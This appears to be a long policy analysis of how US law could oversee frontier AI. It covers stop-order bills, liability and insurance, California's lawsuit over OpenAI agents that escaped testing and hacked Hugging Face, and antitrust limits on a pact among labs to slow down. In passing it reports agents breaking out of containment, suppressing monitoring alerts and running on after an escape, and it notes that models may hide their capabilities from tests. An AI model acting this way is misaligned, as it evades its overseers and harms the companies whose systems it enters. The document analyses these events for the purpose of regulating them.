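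| Sanders–Casar ban | Model meets the definition | Congress, then a new agency | Evidence that the model fits | Normal court review | Pause covers development |

### One break-in under every proposal

Suppose a very large developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Its agents escape, break into another company's systems and cause $20 million in damage. The developer stops the test but wants to resume it the following week.

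| Proposal | Could the government stop the next test? |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the next test carries a material risk of catastrophe |
| Anthropic's draft | Only on similar grounds, and only if a judge agrees |
| S. 2938 | No, because nobody is releasing the model |
| Development licence or charter | Yes, if the developer broke a condition on containment |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Yes, if the pause covers this kind of model |

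Homeland Security might argue that the incident stopped being "structured testing" once the agents entered another company's systems. But Lieu's bill would still exempt the model because the developer doesn't offer it to anyone. The bill therefore doesn't cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, even though it responds to them.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft do not require that $1 billion of damage has already occurred. The $20 million break-in is evidence about what might happen next. If the agents had reached only a company's old sales records, an official would struggle to show a risk of catastrophe. If they had reached the controls of a power grid, the danger could be very serious even if the damage were just as low. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed AI incident has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so every early use of these powers would depend on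 a prediction of future harm.

Neither bill specifies how likely a catastrophe must be. A developer could call a 1% chance too small to be "material", while a regulator could reasonably disagree if thousands of lives were at stake. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to publish methods for judging the risk and apply them in each case, which would make decisions more predictable.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials some weaker options. The developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours, and the new Under Secretary for AI Security could order a special assessment. But unless they declared an imminent catastrophe, officials would have no clear power to keep the test closed until the developer had repaired its test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on containment after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for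 AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A rule requiring an independent check of the repairs before any test resumes after an escape would fill this gap without requiring a licence for every model.

### Do licences protect the leading companies?

A company that already has a licence may welcome a rule that keeps competitors waiting for one, which was a common suspicion about Altman's 2023 proposal. High thresholds would partly address this concern, because start-ups with small models would not need a licence. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add only 0.3% to that spending.

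Delay is a bigger burden than the audit fee. The same developer spends about $28 million a month, so a three-month wait for approval would cost it roughly $83 million with no new product to sell. An established company would keep earning money from its older models. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by setting a deadline for decisions and giving the agency enough staff to meet it. Approving models automatically when the deadline passes would be a mistake, because developers could then benefit from overwhelming the agency with paperwork.

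### What officials can know

Developers understand their models better than any official does, and they hold most of the evidence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new Under Secretary's tasks, which would include reviewing every incident report, licensing verifiers and advising on emergency orders. The bill gives the office 180 days to write its main rules, but the only income it provides is a fee to cover the cost of registration.

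King defends licensed verifiers in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* because they can change their methods without waiting for Congress. They would also have access to unredacted records and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Using licensed verifiers is a good way to address the shortage of expertise if enough competent ones exist. Officials would still need their own experts to decide which verifiers deserve a licence and whether an alarm is justified.

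Verifiers do less to solve the problem of outdated thresholds. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third of the previous year's level every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Officials could not then issue an emergency order against it under the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous it was, because the power applies only above 10²⁶ operations and they may only raise that figure. The 2024 Senate bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to its definition at least every two years. A better rule would let officials extend the emergency power to any model that shows a listed dangerous ability in a test, regardless of how much computing was used to train it.

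### Models that nobody can recall

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to the developer will not delete those copies. An off switch is useless for the same reason. S. 2938 counts an open-source release as deployment, so the testing it requires must happen before the release. Among these proposals, only rules that apply before publication offer much protection against a dangerous open-weight model.

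Publishing weights also has benefits, since independent researchers can study the model and small companies can use it without depending on a large one. A rule could therefore require stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a release through the developer's servers, where the developer can still correct a mistake. Such a rule would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model abroad. But the break-ins of 2026 came from companies' own tests and training, where a stop order would work. The FRONTIER Act would also bind others who knowingly help a developer defy an order, which might well include a cloud partner that kept running the model.

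### Political misuse, and refusing to act

An administration could use the power to stop a model to punish a developer whose chatbot criticised the president, or to help a competitor. Even a private threat might change a company's behaviour. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. No other federal official, including the president, may stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

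The protection has a serious gap because courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for up to 45 days, long enough to ruin a product launch, then let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. Congress could keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act and much of the protection in Anthropic's draft by letting the Secretary act at once but requiring a judge to review the order within a week or two.

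The opposite failure is for an official to refuse to act. CityNews reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he regards as an engine of the stock market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also has close dealings with the industry. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his official decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the case that prompted the criticism.

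If only one official can stop a model, a refusal does more damage, because nobody else in the federal government could step in on the same ground. A verifier could refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, who would have to consider an order but could decide against one without explaining why. Congress could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and send a copy to its committees. It could also bar anyone with a financial interest in AI or chip companies from making the decision.

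## Who is liable when a frontier model causes harm?

Federal law gives no American official a special power to stop a frontier model, but a court can make a developer pay for the damage its model does. Liability can therefore work as a form of oversight, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Officials, who know less about the company's models than it does, don't have to tell it how.

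### How the prospect of paying changes behaviour

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public safety, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test environment properly for $10 million, which would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. On average the precaution saves

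(0.05 − 0.01) × $500 million = $20 million

so it is worth buying. A strictly liable developer makes this comparison for itself, because it will have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, a court makes a similar comparison after the accident, and the developer pays if it skipped a precaution that was worth its cost.

Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining 1% risk, so each test looks $5 million cheaper than it is, and the developer may run too many. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that risk as well, and courts don't have to decide what counted as reasonable care in a field whose methods change every few months. The drawback is that a developer has to pay for harm even if it did everything right.

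American courts have not settled which liability rule applies to AI. They mostly reserve strict liability for defective products and abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In other cases, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product because it is an online service that keeps changing, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

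The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but companies cannot, so it would not help a business whose servers an AI agent had attacked.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls, and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

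California's first claim against OpenAI is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. In its second claim, public nuisance, the state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

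Both claims depend heavily on OpenAI's own admissions. According to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. These were not 80 successful attacks, and a company that looks harder for escapes will find more of them. But the gap between the two numbers supports the state's claim that the public had incomplete information.

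The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it had made for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A later incident may be more damaging, because OpenAI could hardly argue by then that nobody had foreseen the problem. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, it detected an escape within minutes, but the complaint says the training run continued for two more hours until staff intervened.

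OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the big AI developers had found. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and kept talking to the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

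This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since an order that binds only OpenAI could help its rivals, but it is a weaker defence of OpenAI's conduct. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios even though few other owners did, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. California's claims are not for negligence, but a judge could reason the same way about what is unfair or unreasonable.

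The case could also hurt California financially. The state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's willingness to sue anyway suggests that his office takes the danger seriously, but the state's dependence on the industry may also tempt it to settle for a small sum.

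### What the penalties would come to

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total depends on how the court counts violations. This table assumes two defendants and compares each total with revenue of about $50 billion a year.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | About 4 minutes |
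| An action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million | About 15 hours |
| A misleading message to one person | 100,000 (invented example) | $500 million | Under 4 days |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but the activity inside its systems lasted only about two and a half days. OpenAI could argue that many of the actions were harmless steps, or parts of a single violation. There is some precedent for the last row. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted the company's misleading communications separately.

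The injunction may still matter more. It would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the work delayed products worth a tenth of OpenAI's revenue by one month, the delay alone would cost

0.1 × $50 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $417 million

which is almost five times the $88 million penalty. A company that ignored the order would also be in contempt of court. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct too, but it would be hard to work out how much a company earned by testing carelessly.

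Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The attorney general has had trouble getting one so far. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies obstructing him. A settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence secret.

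### Other states and the FTC

Several other authorities are looking at the same events. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it had outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted the injunction, Florida would achieve much of what the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are meant to do, without a federal official having to find that a catastrophe was imminent.

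The FTC is investigating the whole industry, which avoids singling out one company. Myrow links the investigation to the Hugging Face attack and warns that such investigations can take years. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally obtains an order, often for 20 years, and seeks fines if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an FTC order from 2012. An order covering several developers could therefore lead to large fines if they broke it. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he may find it awkward to confront companies working with the administration.

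### Treating an agent's act like a person's

The federal hacking statute fits AI agents badly because it punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers, but nobody has shown that any employee intended it.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would address this gap. It would let people sue a developer in federal court if its AI system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to the National Law Review. The draft would leave state law in place. Its approach resembles the rule that an employer is liable for what its staff do at work, even if it told them not to.

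The draft would probably help someone hacked by an AI agent, because a person who did the same thing would be breaking the law. It would help less when a chatbot fails to warn anyone about a dangerous user, since ordinary people usually have no legal duty to warn. Courts would also have to decide how to apply laws that depend on intent. They could ask what the agent was trying to do, but experts can disagree about that even with the full transcripts.

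Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, so the subject interests members of both parties. Any law on agents has to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave the agent its task. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect prices from a competitor's website, and the agent steals a password to do it. The developer is better placed to train agents not to steal, while the customer chose the task and the permissions. Letting the victim sue both companies would protect the victim, and the companies could then argue over how much each should pay.

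They might also agree on those shares in advance by contract. The National Law Review advises businesses to review the clauses in their AI contracts that limit liability or make one side cover the other's losses. A powerful developer could use such clauses to pass much of the cost of its mistakes to its customers, which would give it less reason to be careful.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

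A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could lower the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The reduction is worth

0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

to society. But the developer can lose no more than its own $500 billion, so the same reduction is worth only $500 million to its owners. If they consider only money, they will spend at most a tenth of what the danger justifies. A start-up worth $5 billion would spend at most $5 million. Liability therefore restrains a company like Google more than a small developer with an equally dangerous model. A catastrophe that killed most people might leave no court to collect anything.

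Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat developing the most unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. He would also have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large to insure, so that the developer pays for risking a catastrophe while it still has the money.

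A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a way of testing models has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $500 million, of which the developer's own assets cover $50 million. That leaves $450 million that ordinary damages would never reach. If the same testing has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that ends up in court, the court would add

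$450 million ÷ 0.05 = $9 billion

to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk before it started testing.

The Hugging Face attack is the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, so ordinary damages might be small compared with the danger the attack revealed.

Weil's proposal has serious difficulties. Nobody can measure a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that has never happened. If an expert persuaded the jury that the chance was 1 in 1,000, the award would rise from $9 billion to $90 billion. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $20 million of damage, $9 billion would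 be 450 times that. Congress could authorise larger awards, but the Constitution would still limit them.

The proposal also depends on near misses resembling the catastrophe. A developer could block the clumsy escapes that lead to lawsuits without fixing a rarer and more dangerous failure, and its legal costs would then fall much faster than the danger.

### Insurance and the nuclear example

Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the same problem. Weil would require developers to carry cover that grows with the harm their models could do. Insurers could then charge careless developers more, inspect their test environments or refuse to cover a model. A refusal would work like a denied licence, except that the insurer would have a financial reason to get the decision right.

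Insurers normally set prices from past losses, which hardly exist for frontier models. A single flaw could also cause thousands of claims at once, and insurers try to avoid losses that arrive together. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. Insurance can also make a developer less careful if the premium stays the same however careful the developer is, so the developer should have to pay the first part of any loss itself.

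Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear power site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The same money covers accidents that a supplier caused, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault.

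In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout recommends making AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against these events, and victims could not sue anyone else. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and even lobby for stricter rules, because insurers would have to pay if those rules failed.

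A shared fund gives each developer a reason to watch the others. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because one company's accident threatened them all. But if six AI developers each promised $10 billion, their $60 billion fund would cover only 1.2% of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The public would bear the rest, so the fund's limit would in effect subsidize the industry. The nuclear industry also has a regulator that licenses every reactor, so its history does not show that insurance could replace licensing.

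### Investors and cloud partners

Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, however much harm their company does. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that AI developers hold incredible liabilities if their models do damage in the real world. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and as a shareholder it would lose at most what it invested.

Some plaintiffs have sued others besides the developer. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), a private lawsuit filed that July, names Altman, ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants. *P.M. v. OpenAI LP* (2023), a privacy lawsuit filed that June, named Microsoft alongside OpenAI. Naming an investor in a complaint is much easier than winning damages from it, because the plaintiff usually has to show that the investor itself did something wrong.

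Congress could change the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should pay for the harm their companies do to outsiders, in proportion to their holdings. If OpenAI owed victims $100 billion more than it had, Microsoft, with a 24% stake, would owe $24 billion. Large investors would have a strong reason to ask about safety before investing. Small investors could do little with the answers, though, and some owners would move their shares into companies with no other assets.

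A narrower rule would hold liable only shareholders with real influence, such as a seat on the board or a right to consult on major decisions. But investors could escape liability by giving up those rights, which are among the few that add a check on a developer. The law could avoid this by basing liability on ownership of a large percentage of the shares instead.

A cloud partner is easier to hold liable for its own conduct. It should be liable if it knew that a customer's agents were attacking other systems and kept running them. This rule needs a duty to check for such attacks, because a supplier that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to avoid finding out. Strict liability for every supplier would go too far, since a company that rents out chips cannot judge every model that runs on them. It would also push developers to build their own data centres, where no outside supplier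 could notice a problem.

### Proving who caused the harm

Lawsuits over a shooting in Canada show how hard causation can be to prove. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. The plaintiffs in 41 cases say that two employees had seen a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

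In November OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge to dismiss the cases. They argue that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as speech and that they had no duty to warn anyone. According to Infobae, they also say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Even if OpenAI was careless, the plaintiffs must show that a call to the police would probably have prevented the shooting.

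Liability is simpler for a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, because computer logs connect the agents to the damage and no human attacker is involved. The hardest cases would involve models with published weights. If someone adapted one to design a weapon, the developer could blame the attacker or argue that another model would have worked just as well.

Courts could make proof easier by presuming that a developer's model caused the harm if the developer failed to keep proper logs. The new European directive similarly lets judges presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Such presumptions will sometimes make an innocent company pay, but they also encourage companies to keep the evidence that would clear them.

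### Slow courts and silent companies

Lawsuits can take far longer than AI models stay in use. A California public nuisance case over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 billion payment due in 19 years affects a company's decisions today about as much as $164 million due now. The managers who took the risk may also have left by then. Courts can add interest to an award. They can also grant a temporary injunction much sooner, but the judge then has to act before seeing most of the evidence.

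Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from publishing information voluntarily, as well as from reporting incidents. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a rival that sees this may decide not to look for such problems. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so staying silent is legally risky too. Courts could strengthen the incentive to disclose by reducing punitive damages for developers that report an incident promptly and increasing them for those that conceal one.

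Employees may grow cautious too. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the July attack. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state requested the names of all staff who have ever voiced safety worries about a model test, including tests unrelated to Hugging Face. Investigators have a good reason to ask, because a warning that managers ignored is strong evidence of carelessness. But an engineer who expects to be named may not put the next warning in writing. The state could get most of the same evidence by first asking for the warnings with names removed, then requesting the names of the few people whose testimony it needs.

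## Can rival developers agree to slow down?

Audits, stop orders and lawsuits mostly act on one developer at a time. If that developer slows down, its rivals can carry on, so several companies now talk about slowing down together. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The idea makes sense in the race model, where a leader can take more precautions if nobody is about to overtake it. OpenAI still listed the clause among its safeguards in a 2023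 essay on planning for AGI.

OpenAI has never invoked its charter's commitment to stop competing with a safety-focused rival that is close to AGI, partly because of how the clause is worded. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safe enough and how close it is to AGI, and the charter gives no one the power to overrule that decision. To apply the clause, OpenAI's managers would have to admit that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. A post summarised in FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic already qualifies. Even if Anthropic is careful enough, there is no agreed way to show that it will probably reach AGI within two years. OpenAI also has investors and enormous computing contracts that it did not have in 2018.

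OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer include the promise to help another project finish first, according to Euronews (2026). That month Altman wrote that the answer to AGI's corrupting power was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

### The letter and the essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The Decoder explains that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not a pause, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and the tools for coordinating do not exist. OpenAI endorsed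 the aim as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which set out three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself might have to pass certain alignment checks before its developer could continue, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests.
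3. The United States and its allies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Amodei divided the third step into four levels of difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second is testing before release, and the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The hardest is a slowdown or pause of AI development as a whole.

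Altman agreed within hours but stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that the first step binds the company that makes the promise, while the other two would also bind its competitors. A chief executive could endorse those two steps in September without giving anything up, because they had no terms yet.

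Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump rejected the idea, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

### What has followed

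| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR has broad access at Anthropic; four organisations have narrower tasks at OpenAI |
| Agreement among developers in democratic countries | None on pace; the White House Accord covers controls and audits |
| Coordination with China | A government dialogue, but no known limits on development |

*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, collects new appeals that several of the same people made on 30 November. Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. In a second essay, Amodei turned his speed limit into a concrete rule. A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for the first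 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of this rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. The company also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

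Rivals have shown little sign of slowing down to match Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic itself released two new frontier models in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports, before putting further releases on hold.

### Why a pact could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", regardless of any justification. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. A promise by rival developers to delay their next models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

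Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which works roughly like this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it.
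5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge, but no company can be sure the others will stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead notes that features such as notification duties, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause reliable but are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

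A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978, engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A frontier developer could answer that an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought its product. Felstead thinks a court might listen, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

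None of this prevents the use of embedded evaluators, because each company can accept them on its own. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and he was right as far as accepting evaluators is concerned.

### Legal routes

| Route | What developers could do | What would remain risky |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a review letter | Share technical warnings, and perhaps carry out a narrowly described plan | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs |
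| Limits set by law | Stop whenever the law requires it | Private deals that go beyond the law |
| Statutory exemption | Agree on limits themselves, on terms set by Congress | Anything outside those terms |

The quickest route is a business review letter. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department and the FTC could also issue general guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. That statement reassured companies that shared technical details of attacks, but it does not settle whether AI developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a slowdown would involve.

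If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. The presence of officials would therefore not make it safe for the signatories of the White House Accord to agree on release dates.

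An antitrust exemption would give developers the most freedom to agree to slow down. An existing law on joint research offers partial protection, according to Holland & Knight, but it was not written for companies that want to do less research. Some senators have sought to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers.

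### A safety pact or a cartel?

Companies could profit from agreeing to slow down. Suppose three developers each spend $5 billion on training a new model every six months. If they agreed to train one every nine months instead, each would cut its yearly training bill from $10 billion to about $6.7 billion, and customers would have no faster rival to turn to.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies from one country would write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that heavy rules would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply.

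David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a similar point about the fixed costs of regulation and says that regulation would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This objection doesn't fit Amodei's proposal, because he wants his rules to apply only to frontier companies. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in an earlier exchange with Sacks that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. As with licences, the objection is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier.

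The content of a pact matters more than its members' motives. Developers have a safety reason to agree on when work on a dangerous model must stop, but not to discuss prices, customers or the launch of harmless products. Congress could limit an antitrust exemption to agreements about stopping such work, let any developer join on equal terms, put a public agency in charge of the thresholds and make the exemption expire after a few years. A pact under those conditions would be close to ordinary regulation, so it might be simpler for Congress to set the limits itself.

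### What would an agreement measure?

| Limit on | How outsiders could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip records, electricity use and data-centre inspections | Better methods achieve more with the same compute |
| Automated research | Evaluators inside the company read logs and talk to researchers | Nobody has an agreed measure |
| Capabilities | Tests before training continues or a model goes into use | A model may hide what it can do |
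| Release dates | Anyone can see them | The developer can keep using the model internally |

Release dates are the easiest to check and probably the least useful, since the July break-in came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds in his second essay.

His speed limit drew on the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can see from outside how fast an AI is improving itself. A data centre that is training its own successor looks much like one that is answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

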